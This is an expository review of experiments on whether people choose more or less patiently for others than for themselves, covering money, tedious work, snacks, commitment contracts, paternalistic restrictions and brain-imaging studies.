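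Whether the experiments used real payments doesn't explain the conflicting results either. Shapiro and Howard both paid out on people's choices and found more patience for others, so hypothetical questions can't be the whole source of the gap. But participants in the *Economics Letters* experiment, whose choices also affected other people's payoffs, became less patient. Among the experiments without such payments, Ziegler and Tunney's and Wang's also had opposite results. Payment may matter less here than in ordinary experiments on patience because the money goes to the recipient, so the chooser loses nothing by choosing carelessly.

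Wording probably matters more. Ziegler and Tunney describe the answers to their "should" questions as views about how self-controlled other people ought to be. Shapiro's participants were deciding what a partner would actually receive, and the gap he found was small. O'Connell and colleagues found more impatience when they asked people to answer from another person's perspective, but that is a different task. The result also depends on the comparison. In Yang and Carlsson's study, husbands were about as patient when choosing for their wives as when choosing for themselves, but more patient than they thought their wives would be.

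The own-present-bias account explains the money results poorly. It predicts a gap only when one payment is immediate, but Howard found a large one with both payments delayed. Shapiro's gap for partners was 0.023 when one payment was immediate and 0.017 when neither was, a negligible difference given standard errors of about 0.01. His participants also had little present bias to begin with. They showed it in 15 percent of comparisons, and in 19 percent they did the reverse, choosing more patiently when the smaller sum was available at once. Deciding for a partner lowered the 15 percent figure by about one percentage point, which was not significant. The affect account fits somewhat better because it predicts only a small gap for money, but Howard's result is hard to reconcile with it.

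There appears to be no meta-analysis comparing patience in choices for oneself and for others. The closest one, in *Intertemporal Prosocial Choice* (Islam, 2022), tests whether delay changes how generous people are, and the evidence it finds on that question is also contradictory. Averaging the money experiments by eye would be unwise because they report different measures (weekly discount factors, annual rates, values of k and shares of choices) and involve recipients as different as a wife and a charity.

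### What choices about money leave out

Some of the gaps may reflect what people know about each other's bills rather than how patient they are. Suppose Ana's rent is due on Friday. She takes the $100 today for herself, but she doesn't know when Ben's rent is due, so she picks the $108 for him. An experimenter would record more patience for Ben, even if Ana cares about the future equally in both cases.

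There is good evidence that bills and savings affect these answers. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, analysed an experiment in Mali and found that people's choices between payments varied with their savings and recent financial shocks. They argue that such experiments may not identify time preferences at all, but can help identify who is short of cash. In focus groups that Shapiro held after his experiment, the most common reason participants gave for waiting was that they had no immediate need for the money and feared they would spend it if they took it now. Several said that waiting paid much better than a bank would.

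This could account for part of the gap in Ahmedabad, where participants were mostly low-income women who knew their own needs better than a partner's. It could account for more of the gap in Ohio, where the students reported an average income of $900 a month and the charities had a steady flow of donations. An experimenter could check by telling choosers about the recipient's finances, or by asking about both people's cash needs and comparing only pairs in similar positions. If the gap disappeared, ignorance of the recipient's needs would be the likely cause.

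A real effect on present bias is also hard to detect with money. Cheung and colleagues' average β for money, 0.938, means that a person with a δ of 1 needs $106.61 later to give up $100 now. If choosing for someone else removed the bias completely, she would accept anything over $100, so only her answers to offers between $100 and $106.61 would change. The offers in Shapiro's 100-rupee question rose in steps of 5, so only one of them, 105 rupees, falls in this range, and none do in his 10-rupee question, where offers rose in steps of 1. For non-monetary rewards, the average β is 0.750, so the range would run from 100 to 133 and the same experiment would have a much better chance of detecting an effect.

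Finally, Ben need not spend the money on the day it arrives, so he and Ana may both feel no temptation while she decides. Work is harder to shift in this way, because someone who has to do a tedious task today feels the tedium today. De Oliveira found less patience for others in an experiment on working time, and suggests that people may make choices about time differently from choices about money.

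## Experiments with work and waiting time

In two experiments, people scheduled tedious work for themselves and for someone else. Kölle and Wenner found less present bias in choices about other people's work. De Oliveira and Jacobson found that people were less patient when choosing for others, which for unpleasant work means leaving more of it until later. Both findings can be right, even though they seem to conflict, because present bias is only one part of impatience.

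### Deciding in advance and on the day

In Kölle and Wenner's experiment, 240 people came to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. The first 110 were in the original study, and the other 130 in a replication with a plan registered in advance. Their work was to convert eight-letter strings into numbers, using a table that changed after every string. Each string took a little over half a minute.

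In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3, both for themselves and, separately, for another participant. In week 2, shortly before the work began, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. At the even exchange rate, they split 50 tasks between the two weeks. At other rates, a task in week 3 replaced anything from half a task to two tasks in week 2. Kölle and Wenner then drew one decision at random and carried it out. Everyone who finished all three sessions earned €40 and did at least ten tasks a week, so postponing work didn't earn anyone more money or save them a trip.

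Comparing the two sets of answers isolates present bias. In week 1 both work dates are in the future, so β cancels out, but in week 2 β discounts the work left for the following week. The tasks, dates and exchange rates are the same in both sets, so if people postpone more work in week 2 than they chose to in week 1, present bias is the likely reason.

Suppose Ana has 50 tasks to split at the even rate, with x of them today and y next week. If δ is 1 and each extra task is more tiring than the last, she might minimise

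x² + βy², where x + y = 50

The solution is x = 50β/(1 + β). Kölle and Wenner's estimates of the exponent were close to the 2 used here. When Ana decides a week ahead, β cancels out and she plans 25 tasks for each date. With a β of 0.91, she does only 23.8 on the day and leaves the rest for later.

The actual averages, across all six exchange rates, were similar.

| | For oneself | For another person |
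|---|---|---|
| Week 2 tasks, decided in advance | 23.85 | 23.35 |
| Week 2 tasks, decided on the day | 22.73 | 23.05 |
| Estimated β | 0.909 to 0.916 | 0.969 to 0.972 |

People planned 4.9 percent more early work for themselves than they accepted on the day, a significant difference (p = 0.001). When they chose for others, the difference was 1.2 percent and not significant. The β for other people's work was not statistically distinguishable from 1, but its standard error was about 0.025, so the data also allow for a mild bias. Better evidence comes from the direct comparison, in which Kölle and Wenner estimated both values of β together and could reject the hypothesis that the two were equal (p < 0.034).

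Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. People should have moved work to week 3 as each week 3 task replaced more week 2 tasks, and 92 percent of choices for others fitted that pattern, compared with 95 percent of choices for oneself. But individuals varied. Kölle and Wenner classified 47 percent of people as present-biased about their own work and 39 percent about someone else's, so many people did postpone some of the other person's work when the day came.

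The experiment may also understate people's present bias about their own work. Each participant made 72 decisions, and only half of them had a decision carried out, so each decision had about a 1 in 144 chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, found far greater present bias about work when the consequence was certain. If certainty has less effect on choices about other people's work, the gap in present bias between choices for oneself and choices for others would be wider in ordinary life.

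Thomas Schelling suggested that people hand choices to friends because they believe a friend will be less tempted. The averages in the table give a rough estimate of how much that would help here. On the day, people did 1.12 fewer tasks than they had planned for themselves. A proxy choosing on the day would have assigned them 0.32 more tasks than they chose, closing only 29 percent of the shortfall. The proxies' choices barely changed between the two weeks, but they assigned a little less early work than people had planned for themselves.

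### Splitting the work between two people

In the remaining decisions, participants divided tasks between themselves and the other person. The difference in present bias should have led them to take on less work on the day than they had volunteered for in advance. If Ana discounts her own future work but not Ben's, her share seems light a week ahead and she volunteers for a lot. On the day, she no longer discounts it, so she takes on less.

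That is roughly what happened when both people had to work in week 2. Participants took on 16.16 tasks when they decided in advance and 15.08 when they decided on the day. But the number also fell when both had to work in week 3, from 15.62 at the first decision to 14.98 at the second. Present bias can't explain that fall, because the work was still a week away at the second decision. The two falls did not differ significantly (p = 0.247). Across all decisions of this kind, Kölle and Wenner could not distinguish β for one's own work from β for the other person's, or either β from 1.

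A person's β in these decisions was also almost uncorrelated with her β when only one person's work was at stake (0.12 for own work and 0.05 for the other person's). Kölle and Wenner suggest that people attend less to dates when they also have to decide who does the work. Opposite tendencies may also have cancelled out, since 56 percent of people leaned towards being more selfish on the day and 42 percent towards being more generous. These figures exclude 58 participants who took on no work at any exchange rate in at least one of the weeks, so they describe the more generous part of the sample.

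The evidence for lower present bias comes from people who had no work of their own at stake when they chose for others. I expect this to matter outside the laboratory when a proxy has something to gain.

### Work today or in six weeks

De Oliveira and Jacobson recruited 220 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who came in pairs of friends. Each student made ten decisions for herself and ten for another person about how to split working time between that day and a session six weeks later. The other person was her friend in half the sessions and an unidentified stranger in the rest. The work was copying passages about the running of Oregon's highways exactly, including the punctuation. The experimenters chose it partly because it was obviously pointless.

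A student could work up to 60 minutes on the first day, and each minute she worked that day saved her R minutes of work six weeks later, with R ranging from 0.5 to 4. At R = 2, for example, she could work one hour on the first day, two hours six weeks later, or something in between. Payment did not depend on the choice, and the $55 for coming back was enough to bring back all but three of the 220 students.

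These students chose to do more of the work early rather than put it off. Even at R = 1, when moving work between the dates did not change the total, they put about 39 of the 60 minutes on the first day. They may have wanted to get it over with, or expected to be busier later in the term.

Half the students knew nothing about how patient the other person was. These students were less patient for others than for themselves, assigning 2.1 fewer minutes of work to the first day (p < 0.01). The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.084), and 2.8 minutes for strangers (p = 0.014), but the difference between friends and strangers was not significant. The overall gap added little work for the recipient. At R = 2, working 2.1 minutes less today means working 4.2 minutes more in six weeks. The distance account predicts the most patience for strangers, whereas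 the estimates show the least.

### Less present bias is not the same as more patience

Kölle and Wenner measured how much people changed their minds when the work became immediate. De Oliveira and Jacobson had people choose at a single moment, with today always one of the dates, and measured how much work they put early. They did not set out to separate β from δ, and their design mixes the two.

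Suppose Ana has a β of 0.91 and a δ of 1 for her own work, and a β of 1 and a δ of 0.85 for Ben's, perhaps because she thinks he would rather put things off. With 50 tasks at the even rate, she assigns Ben 23 early tasks whether she decides in advance or on the day. She assigns herself 25 early tasks if she decides in advance and 23.8 if she decides on the day. She has no present bias about Ben's work, but she is less patient with it than with her own.

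There is a hint of this in the Cologne data. When people decided in advance, they assigned others half a task less early work than they assigned themselves. One of Kölle and Wenner's estimates puts the weekly δ at 1.026 for own work and 0.972 for another person's. The length of the delay then matters a lot, because β applies once and δ applies every week. Using the β values from the same estimate (0.916 and 0.969), the weight on later work relative to work today is:

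- After one week: 0.94 for oneself and 0.94 for another person.
- After six weeks: 1.07 for oneself and 0.82 for another person.

So the same numbers imply almost equal patience over Cologne's one-week delay and less patience for others over the six weeks in Massachusetts. They also imply that people would do more than half of their own work early, as the American students did. This extrapolation is rough, since neither δ was significantly different from 1. Kölle and Wenner also warn against relying on the δ estimates because the experiment did not vary anything that would determine them precisely. But the extrapolation shows that the two experiments need not contradict each other.

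Differences in method don't settle whether people are more or less patient for others than for themselves, either. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) made choosing for others costly to the chooser, and the most common pattern was more impatience for others.

### Mistaken beliefs about other people

De Oliveira and Jacobson think their students were trying to give others what they wanted but wrongly believed that others were impatient. After the experiment, the students rated their own patience and that of the friend they came with. Among those who had received no information, 34 percent rated the friend as less patient than themselves, 22 percent as more patient, and the rest as equally patient. Both members of each pair answered, and if Ben is less patient than Ana, then Ana is more patient than Ben, so the first two figures would match if all the ratings were accurate.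 The imbalance was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and nobody was paid for accuracy.

The other half of the students saw how patient the recipient claimed to be, on a five-point scale, just before choosing for them. If mistaken beliefs caused the gap, seeing this rating should have shrunk it.

- For friends, the gap went from 1.35 fewer minutes to almost exactly zero. The change was not significant (p = 0.211).
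- For strangers, it went from 2.83 fewer minutes to 2.51. The change was not significant (p = 0.876), and the gap stopped being significant mainly because the estimate became noisier.

Information may have helped with friends, but there is little sign that it helped with strangers. I don't think this shows much about motives, because the students hardly seem to have used the information. They did not assign significantly more early work to recipients who called themselves patient, and recipients' self-ratings did not predict how they scheduled their own work either. The informed sessions also took place about a year and a half after the uninformed ones, with different students, so something other than the information may have changed.

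De Oliveira and Jacobson reject paternalism as an explanation for putting off other people's tasks, because people see delay as less responsible and a paternalist would be unlikely to push someone towards the less responsible option. That seems right, but people might still put off someone else's task out of a simpler kindness, because sparing them some tedium today feels like a favour.

Better evidence on beliefs comes from Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naïveté*, an online experiment with similar work. Participants had an average β of 0.82. They estimated other people's β fairly accurately, at 0.87, but put their own at 1.03. People may therefore think others are less patient than themselves mostly because they overestimate their own patience.

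If Ana believes that Ben has a β of 0.87 and wants to choose as he would, she should cut his early work from 25 tasks to 23.3 when the day arrives. Participants in the Cologne experiment cut it by 0.3 tasks on average. Kölle and Wenner conclude that people choosing for others are probably paternalistic and treat present bias as something to correct. But a chooser who feels no temptation and doesn't consider what Ben would pick would behave the same way. The experiment didn't measure beliefs about present bias, so the results fit both explanations.

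The chooser's own state can also distort her beliefs. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, some participants did a tedious task and said how much more of it they would do for extra pay, while others earned money for accurately predicting their answers. The predictors' own tiredness distorted these predictions more than it distorted predictions about their own future willingness to work. A proxy who has just finished a long shift may therefore misjudge how much work someone else is willing to do.

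### Dread

Dread could also explain the Massachusetts result, without any mistaken beliefs about patience. People often want to get unpleasant things over with because waiting for them is itself unpleasant. If Ana dreads her own work but not Ben's, she will do hers early and see less reason to hurry his. The affect account would then predict that people choose more patiently for others than for themselves when rewards are tempting, and less patiently when chores are dreaded.

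Sun and Cui (2016), in *Negative Discounting*, found this pattern in hypothetical choices. In all ten situations, people wanted unpleasant events to happen sooner when choosing for themselves than when choosing for a stranger, and the difference was significant or marginally significant in seven. In a second experiment, people chose between paying a tax of 100 yuan now and paying a different amount in a year. The average discount rate was negative for oneself and positive for others, which means that people would on average rather pay 100 yuan now than a slightly smaller sum later, but did not choose that way for someone else. Zhang and colleagues' result on monetary losses is consistent with this.

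The evidence on physical pain is less consistent. In *Dreading the pain of others?*, Story, Chowdhury and colleagues ran two experiments with 130 people in total. Participants were willing to increase another person's pain to avoid delaying it, but less willing than they were with their own. *Social discounting of pain*, from the same group, found that people preferred sooner pain as much for a fairly distant acquaintance as for themselves.

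Dread fits the results of the six-week experiment better than those of the Cologne one, where people scheduled almost exactly half of their own work early when the exchange rate was even. A week may be too short for dread to build up, or the coding task may not have been unpleasant enough to cause it.

### Time off as the reward

Three experiments with time off found impatience for others even when the outcome was pleasant, which dread can't explain. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *The Self–Other Decision Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, asked 95 Chinese students to imagine that they or a friend had been studying hard. The students chose between a one-day extracurricular activity tomorrow and a two-day one in a week. Fifteen of the 45 students choosing for themselves took the single day, compared with 30 of the 50 choosing for a friend.

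A second experiment, with 102 students, had the same result and added a scenario about athletes in training who could go on a trip. The students also rated each option as a gain or loss on a scale from −3 to 3. Those choosing for a friend rated one day at 1.18 and two days at 0.67, while those choosing for themselves rated the two about the same.

That is odd if the activity is simply a treat, since two days of it should be worth more than one. Zhao and colleagues argue that people choosing for others notice that the time off displaces study or training. In their third experiment, with 206 students, those choosing for others rated study and training as more important than the time off, while those choosing for themselves saw no significant difference.

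The students in the third experiment then made a real choice for themselves, between a 15-minute break in that day's class and a 30-minute break the following week. Of those who had just chosen for themselves, 24 percent took the shorter break, compared with 38 percent of those who had just chosen for a friend. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing for a friend had made students think about the drawbacks of time off, and that the effect carried over. But each condition was a whole class, so the gap may come from other differences between the two classes, such as how badly they wanted a break that day.

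I doubt that these choices show impatience in the usual sense. The sooner option also gave less time off, so a student who thought her friend should get back to work would pick it even if she didn't care about the delay. To separate the two motives, an experimenter could offer one day off either tomorrow or next week, and then offer one or two days off starting on the same date. If people chose the earlier day more often for a friend than for themselves, that would be impatience on the friend's behalf. If they only chose the shorter break more often for a friend, they would just be stricter about other people's leisure.

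## Experiments with food and treats, and with limits set for other people

A choice between chocolate and celery is a kind of patience choice, because chocolate gives pleasure now and celery benefits health much later. The effect of reduced temptation should also be easier to see with food than with money, because present bias is stronger for non-monetary rewards. Both the β account and the affect account predict that Ana will pick celery more often for Ben than for herself. Most experiments with adults have not found this, and people choosing for friends and family often do the opposite.

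### Indulgent food for friends

*Goal Management in Sequential Choices* (Laran, 2010) reported six experiments on choices for oneself and for family or friends. A press summary, *Apples for me, Doritos for you* (2010), describes one in which participants made four choices in a row from 16 items. Some were healthy, such as raisins and celery sticks, and others were indulgent, such as cookies, Doritos and ice cream. Participants choosing for themselves balanced the two kinds, while those choosing for a friend picked mostly indulgent items.

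Laran attributes the difference to the goals people have in mind. Someone choosing four snacks for herself wants both pleasure and health, and can get some of each by picking celery after a chocolate bar. When she chooses for a friend, she thinks mainly about pleasure, so the chocolate bar gives her no reason to pick celery next. This explanation covers how people combine several choices, but not what they would pick if they chose only one snack.

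In a final experiment, Laran made people aware of a health goal, and their choices for others became more balanced. This fits the goal account well, since a reminder about health shouldn't change how much people crave ice cream meant for a friend.

Laran also studied shoppers leaving a supermarket and found the same pattern, with equally indulgent purchases for families, friends and roommates. But some of those shoppers may have bought what the others had asked for. There is also an innocent explanation for the four-item experiment. Ana can balance her snacks against what else she has eaten today, but she doesn't know what Ben has eaten, and he can balance his own snacks later.

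### Healthier snacks for strangers and mothers

Lusk, Marette and Norwood (2014), in *The Paternalist Meets His Match*, found a gap in the other direction, with people choosing more healthily for others than for themselves, but only after they received nutritional information. The study asked more than 300 people in two cities, one in the United States and one in France, to choose between apples and cookies.

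The recipients wanted healthier food than they expected others to give them, even before they had the information. Lusk and his co-authors attribute this to people's belief that they eat more healthily than everyone else. More than 75 percent of recipients preferred their own choices to the ones made for them.

Marette, Issanchou and colleagues (2015), in *Are children more paternalistic than their mothers when choosing snacks?*, studied pairs who knew each other much better. They asked 111 mothers in Dijon and 112 children, mostly aged 9 to 11, to fill take-home bags with five snacks, choosing between pouches of stewed apple and chocolate bars. Everyone filled one bag for themselves and then one for the other member of the pair. An experimenter then read out, twice, that the stewed apple had more vitamins and less sugar and was healthier, and everyone filled two more bags. Each participant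 took home one bag, drawn at random.

Before the message, 51 percent of mothers gave their child fewer apple pouches than they took themselves, which Marette and colleagues call indulgent. Among the children, 67 percent gave their mother more pouches than they took themselves, which the researchers call paternalistic.

Those labels come from comparing each bag with the chooser's own. Comparing it with the recipient's own bag gives a different impression. Before the message, the bags that mothers filled for their children did not differ significantly from those the children filled for themselves, and the bags that children filled for their mothers did not differ significantly from those the mothers filled for themselves. Mothers preferred the apple to the chocolate, whereas children liked the two about equally. So a child who gave her mother more apple may just have known her mother's taste,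 which Marette and colleagues think is likely. They add that some children may have wanted to look good to their mothers.

The message changed what people chose for themselves.

| Average apple pouches out of five, chosen for oneself | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 2.62 | 3.42 |
| Children | 1.98 | 3.31 |

The mothers underestimated how much the message would change their children's choices, and now gave them significantly less apple than the children picked for themselves. The benevolence account predicts this gap when the chooser's belief about the recipient is out of date.

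### Pleasing people and looking after them

Closeness between the chooser and the recipient could explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. Laran's participants chose for friends and family, whom people like to please, while Lusk and colleagues' participants chose for anonymous strangers. A snack for a friend is also something like a gift, and a host who serves celery may seem stingy or disapproving. People don't have that worry when they choose for a stranger who will never find out who chose.

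Responsibility for another person's health should make people less indulgent. Marette and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues, in which people were more willing to give smokers with diabetes nicotine patches than the same value in cash. But responsibility can't fully explain how people choose for others, because mothers are more responsible for a child's diet than almost anyone, and the mothers in Dijon were the indulgent ones.

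What people think about when they choose seems to matter more than who they are. Laran's reminder and the nutrition messages in the other two experiments all led to healthier choices for others, but their effect on the gap between choices for oneself and for others was less consistent. Nutrition information created a gap among Lusk and colleagues' participants, left the mothers' gap about the same, and nearly closed the children's, because the children changed the snacks they chose for themselves more than those they chose for their mothers.

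None of these experiments separated the wish to give someone pleasure from the wish to make a good impression. An experimenter could do so by telling half the choosers that their friend will never learn who picked the food. If those choosers still picked mostly ice cream, they would probably be trying to give the friend pleasure.

### Young children

Some of the clearest evidence that people are less tempted when choosing for others comes from young children. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children's Reasoning about Future Preferences* (Lee and Atance, 2016) reviews an experiment in which 3-year-olds took their own rewards at once but more often picked the later reward when choosing for the experimenter. In another, kindergarten children who did not wait for a reward themselves said that a "smart" child would wait.

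Lee and Atance tested whether children can set aside what they want now. In their first experiment, 49 children aged 3 and 4 saw five pairs of items, such as Kool-Aid and coffee, or picture books and newspapers. Some children said which item in each pair they would like best when they were grown up. Others answered for an unfamiliar child, described as either a lot like them or not a lot like them. The correct choice was the adult item for the future and the child's item for the present.

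The children answered more accurately for another child than for themselves, and the other child's similarity to them made no difference. But this first experiment had only 16 or 17 children in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of similarity. In a second experiment, children were least accurate for themselves, more accurate for a friend and most accurate for an unfamiliar child, though only the difference between themselves and the unfamiliar child was significant. Age also matters, since 5-year-olds in an earlier study with the same task got nearly everything right, even when answering for themselves.

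At this age, a present desire does seem to interfere with predicting a later one. Lee and Atance describe experiments in which children ate pretzels until they were thirsty and then said what they would like the next day. The children tended to ask for water, although they normally preferred pretzels. Loewenstein expected visceral states to cause this error, and a child who answers for somebody else may avoid it.

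Even so, most of these tasks measure prediction rather than patience. Children who say that another child will one day like coffee are predicting correctly, but nobody has to wait. Only the choice of rewards for the experimenter resembles Ana choosing for Ben, and the result has other possible explanations. A 3-year-old may think that adults are good at waiting, or may not care much when the experimenter gets her treat.

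### Harsher contracts for other people

Besides choosing a reward, people can choose rules that penalise someone for giving in to temptation later. A commitment contract is a voluntary agreement of this kind, such as a promise to give away $100 for every week without a visit to the gym. The money can go to a charity the person supports or, in a harsher version, to an "anti-charity", an organisation the person opposes.

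In *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self*, Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEps (2023) asked people which version they would pick. Four of their five experiments compared choices for oneself with choices for others. The table gives the percentage who picked the anti-charity.

| Experiment | Participants | For self | For a stranger | For a close friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
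| Letter-finding task, real money | 252 | 4 | 33 | – |
| New Year's resolutions | 400 | 38 | 51 | – |
| Exercising three times a week | 1,001 | 39 | 50 | – |
| Exercise, with friends added | 1,106 | 46 | 58 | 45 |

The gap in the first row is more than twice as large as the others, and self-interest may have inflated it. Each participant had $2.50 and lost 25 cents for every wrong answer. Those choosing for a partner lost money when the partner answered wrongly, so they had a financial reason to pick whichever contract would make the partner try hardest, and the partner was the one who hated the organisation. The other three experiments were hypothetical and gave the chooser no such stake, so their gaps of 11 to 13 percentage points are a better guide.

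In the remaining experiment, 150 people rated the anti-charity contract as more effective than the ordinary one but much less morally appropriate. The gap between choices for oneself and for others could therefore arise because people care less about morality when somebody else signs the contract, or because they believe harsh contracts work better on others. Brimhall and colleagues' evidence favours the second explanation. Ratings of effectiveness predicted choices about equally well for oneself and for others, but people rated the anti-charity contract as more effective for others. In the larger exercise experiments, this difference in beliefs statistically accounted for more than 60 percent of the gap, while moral ratings accounted for less than 6 percent.

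This evidence is correlational, and some people may have adjusted their ratings to justify a choice they had already made. In the experiment with friends, everybody chose first and rated afterwards. But the explanation fits Fedyk's finding that people see present bias in others and not in themselves. Someone who thinks she has no self-control problem won't see much use in a harsh contract to control her behavior.

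It also counts against a lack of empathy as the cause. People expected the threat of funding the anti-charity to motivate a stranger more, but they should have expected it to motivate the stranger less if they underestimated how much the stranger would hate funding it.

It is less certain that harsh contracts are good for people. Brimhall and colleagues analysed 17,654 contracts on stickK, a website for such commitments, and found that fewer than a third put any money at stake. Users who risked money were 60 percentage points more likely to report success, and pledging the money to an anti-charity added another 6 points. But users chose their own contracts, and the most determined users may have chosen the harshest.

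### Removing the impatient option

A still stronger limit is to take an option away. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, 303 people in Cologne decided which payments a later participant could have. One of the menus was:

- Nothing today and €15 in six months.
- €3 today and €10 in six months.
- €5 today and €1 in six months.

Participants could remove any options as long as they left at least one. They could also write the other person a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed.

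Participants removed the least patient option from the other person's menu 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. About 45 percent of participants set only a minimum level of patience, and 38 percent never removed anything. Removals became 2.9 percentage points more frequent for each extra euro that impatience would cost the other person. Participants who had restricted a menu said 65 percent of the time that the shorter menu was better for the other person, and 26 percent of the time that it was worse. Most restrictions were therefore paternalistic in the strict sense that the people who imposed them thought they would help.

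Few of the restrictions were needed. When Ambuehl and colleagues let participants choose for themselves from the same menus without restrictions, 78 percent of choices were for the most patient option and 8 percent were for the least patient. Participants had guessed 56 percent for the most patient option and 19 percent for the least patient. They may have underestimated other people's patience, but people also tend to spread their guesses too evenly when asked to guess a distribution.

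The preference for patience was weaker in a larger and more varied sample. *Far from free* (Brütt and Ernst, 2025) repeated the design with 600 adults representative of the US population. These participants removed the least patient option 32 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the Germans did, but they removed the middle option 16 percent of the time. They removed 24 percent of options overall, which implies that they removed the most patient one about 24 percent of the time. Brütt and Ernst conclude that the general population may prefer to push others towards a compromise. Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern, although Brütt and Ernst excluded people who failed comprehension questions.

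Brütt and Ernst also varied whether the other person was among the most or the least similar to the participant in traits such as religion, politics and age. Similarity had no detectable effect on how often people removed options, but it seemed to change their reasons. Restrictions for similar people followed what participants believed the other person would choose, while restrictions for dissimilar people followed the participants' own preferences more closely. The finding about reasons comes from an unplanned analysis.

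People interfere less when they trust the other person's knowledge. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), giving decision-makers full information about their choice cut interventions by more than 60 percent. People who still intervened tended to impose their own preference.

### Disapproval of impatience or less temptation

If people limit others' choices to correct present bias, they should loosen the limits when no payment is immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying every payment on some menus by a week. With the delay, participants took €0.31 less of the early money for themselves and predicted that others would take €0.23 less, so they recognized that delay makes people more patient. But they did not loosen their limits. The most they let others take early fell by €0.10, a tightening that was not statistically significant.

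The people who removed options also could not have been trying to spare recipients a struggle with temptation, because recipients ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked one that was. Removing an option changed what some recipients got without reducing the temptation any of them faced. The most likely remaining motive is disapproval of impatience, whether or not present bias causes it. Kölle and Wenner's suggestion that people choosing for others treat present bias as something to correct may therefore be too specific, at least for money.

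Ambuehl and colleagues found that the most patient people set the strictest limits on other people's choices. Among participants who removed any options, the most patient let others take about €1 less today than the least patient did, on menus where the largest early payment was €4 to €6. The difference grew to about €1.60 when participants had to pick a single option for the other person. This pattern fits the idea that people reason from their own ideals, so that Ana steers Ben towards what she thinks is right for herself. If people instead reasoned from their own mistakes and removed the options they regret taking, the least patient would set the strictest limits.

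The German participants' views on Swiss taxes, which wouldn't affect them, followed the same pattern. Those who binge drank less often were more in favour of higher alcohol taxes, and non-smokers were more in favour of higher tobacco taxes.

Participants projected their own preferences onto recipients, but they also responded to what they knew about them. They allowed €0.31 less early money to people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than to people who were impatient and happy about it. When they knew little about the recipient, they assumed that others would choose much as they would. The most patient participants' limits affected more people than other participants' limits did, although the most patient participants didn't expect this.

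So someone who hands her money to a patient friend will probably get patient decisions, and someone who hands it to an impatient friend may not. Reduced temptation instead predicts that even an impatient friend will choose patiently for her, because he isn't tempted himself. The experiments on limits can't rule that out, since they used money and the people setting the limits had nothing tempting in front of them. The food experiments don't settle it either, because none of those with adults varied the choosers' hunger, and the families in Dijon took their snacks home rather than eating them there. People may well feel less craving when they choose a friend's dessert and still pick the ice cream, because they want the friend to enjoy it.

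## Brain imaging, eye tracking and the consistency of choices for others

A person's choice for someone else doesn't show whether she feels tempted herself. In two small brain-imaging studies, areas that respond to rewards became more active when money was available immediately, but only if the person in the scanner would receive it. This fits the idea that people feel less temptation when they choose for others. An eye-tracking experiment suggests that inattention may explain at least part of the gap in patience between choices for oneself and choices for others. People look less carefully at the options when they choose for a stranger and answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers can look like patience.

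### Reward areas and the recipient

Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011), in *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, scanned the brains of 28 young adults while they chose between a sum of money and a larger sum two or four weeks later. The participants made 40 choices for themselves and 40 for a stranger. The smaller sums ranged from €5 to €40, and the larger ones were 1 to 50 percent higher. In some choices the smaller sum was available that day, while in the others both sums were at least two weeks away.

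The design came from a 2004 experiment by McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen, who found that parts of the brain's reward system were more active when one of the options was immediate. Albrecht and colleagues also found that when people chose for themselves, an immediate option raised activity in the ventral striatum, a small area deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, and in two areas near the front of the brain. It did not have this effect when the money was for the stranger.

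People's choices were more patient for the stranger overall, but moderate discounters were less patient for the stranger than for themselves. Strong discounters chose the later sum 39 percent of the time for themselves and 47 percent for the stranger, while moderate discounters chose it 67 percent of the time for themselves and 63 percent for the stranger. People also took the smaller sum more often when it was immediate than when it was delayed, whoever the money was for. Albrecht and colleagues had expected this present bias only when people chose for themselves. If activity in the reward areas caused the bias, it should have disappeared along with that activity when people chose for the stranger.

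In a follow-up by Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2013), *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, thirty volunteers in a scanner watched someone else choose between the same options instead of making the decisions themselves. The choices were sometimes for them and sometimes for a stranger. The chooser was working with the experimenters and followed the pattern of choices from the first study, but the volunteers received real money. The volunteers' reward areas again responded to an immediate option only when they would receive the money themselves. Three other areas responded to an immediate option regardless of who would receive the money.

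So the response does not depend on having to make the choice. People who hand a decision to a friend may still react to the immediate reward while the friend decides, even though they can no longer choose it themselves.

Both samples were small, and the studies shared a research group and a set of options, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The brain activity is also hard to interpret. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that people were more engaged with their feelings when the immediate reward was their own, but they acknowledge that this is a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from an active brain area to a mental state. This inference is weak when an area responds to many things, and the ventral striatum also responds to the size of a reward and the chance of getting it. *Dissociable Neural Processes Underlying Risky Decisions for Self Versus Other* reports more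 activity there when people made risky choices for themselves than when they made them for someone else. The difference in activity may therefore mean only that people care less about a stranger's money, whenever it arrives.

A larger study, *Temporal discounting for self and friends in adolescence* (van de Groep, Sweijen and colleagues, 2023), found no difference in patience between choices for oneself and for a best friend. The researchers scanned 96 people in the Netherlands, aged 10 to 20, who chose between €2 to €8 now and €10 after two days to six months. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more patient, participants averaged 0.58 for themselves and 0.56 for their friend. The researchers found no difference in brain activity either. One possible reason is that adolescents assume their friends want what they want.

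This doesn't contradict the results for strangers, because people in several of the money experiments also chose for friends much as they chose for themselves. The Dutch study also could not compare immediate with delayed options as Albrecht and colleagues did, because every choice included an immediate reward.

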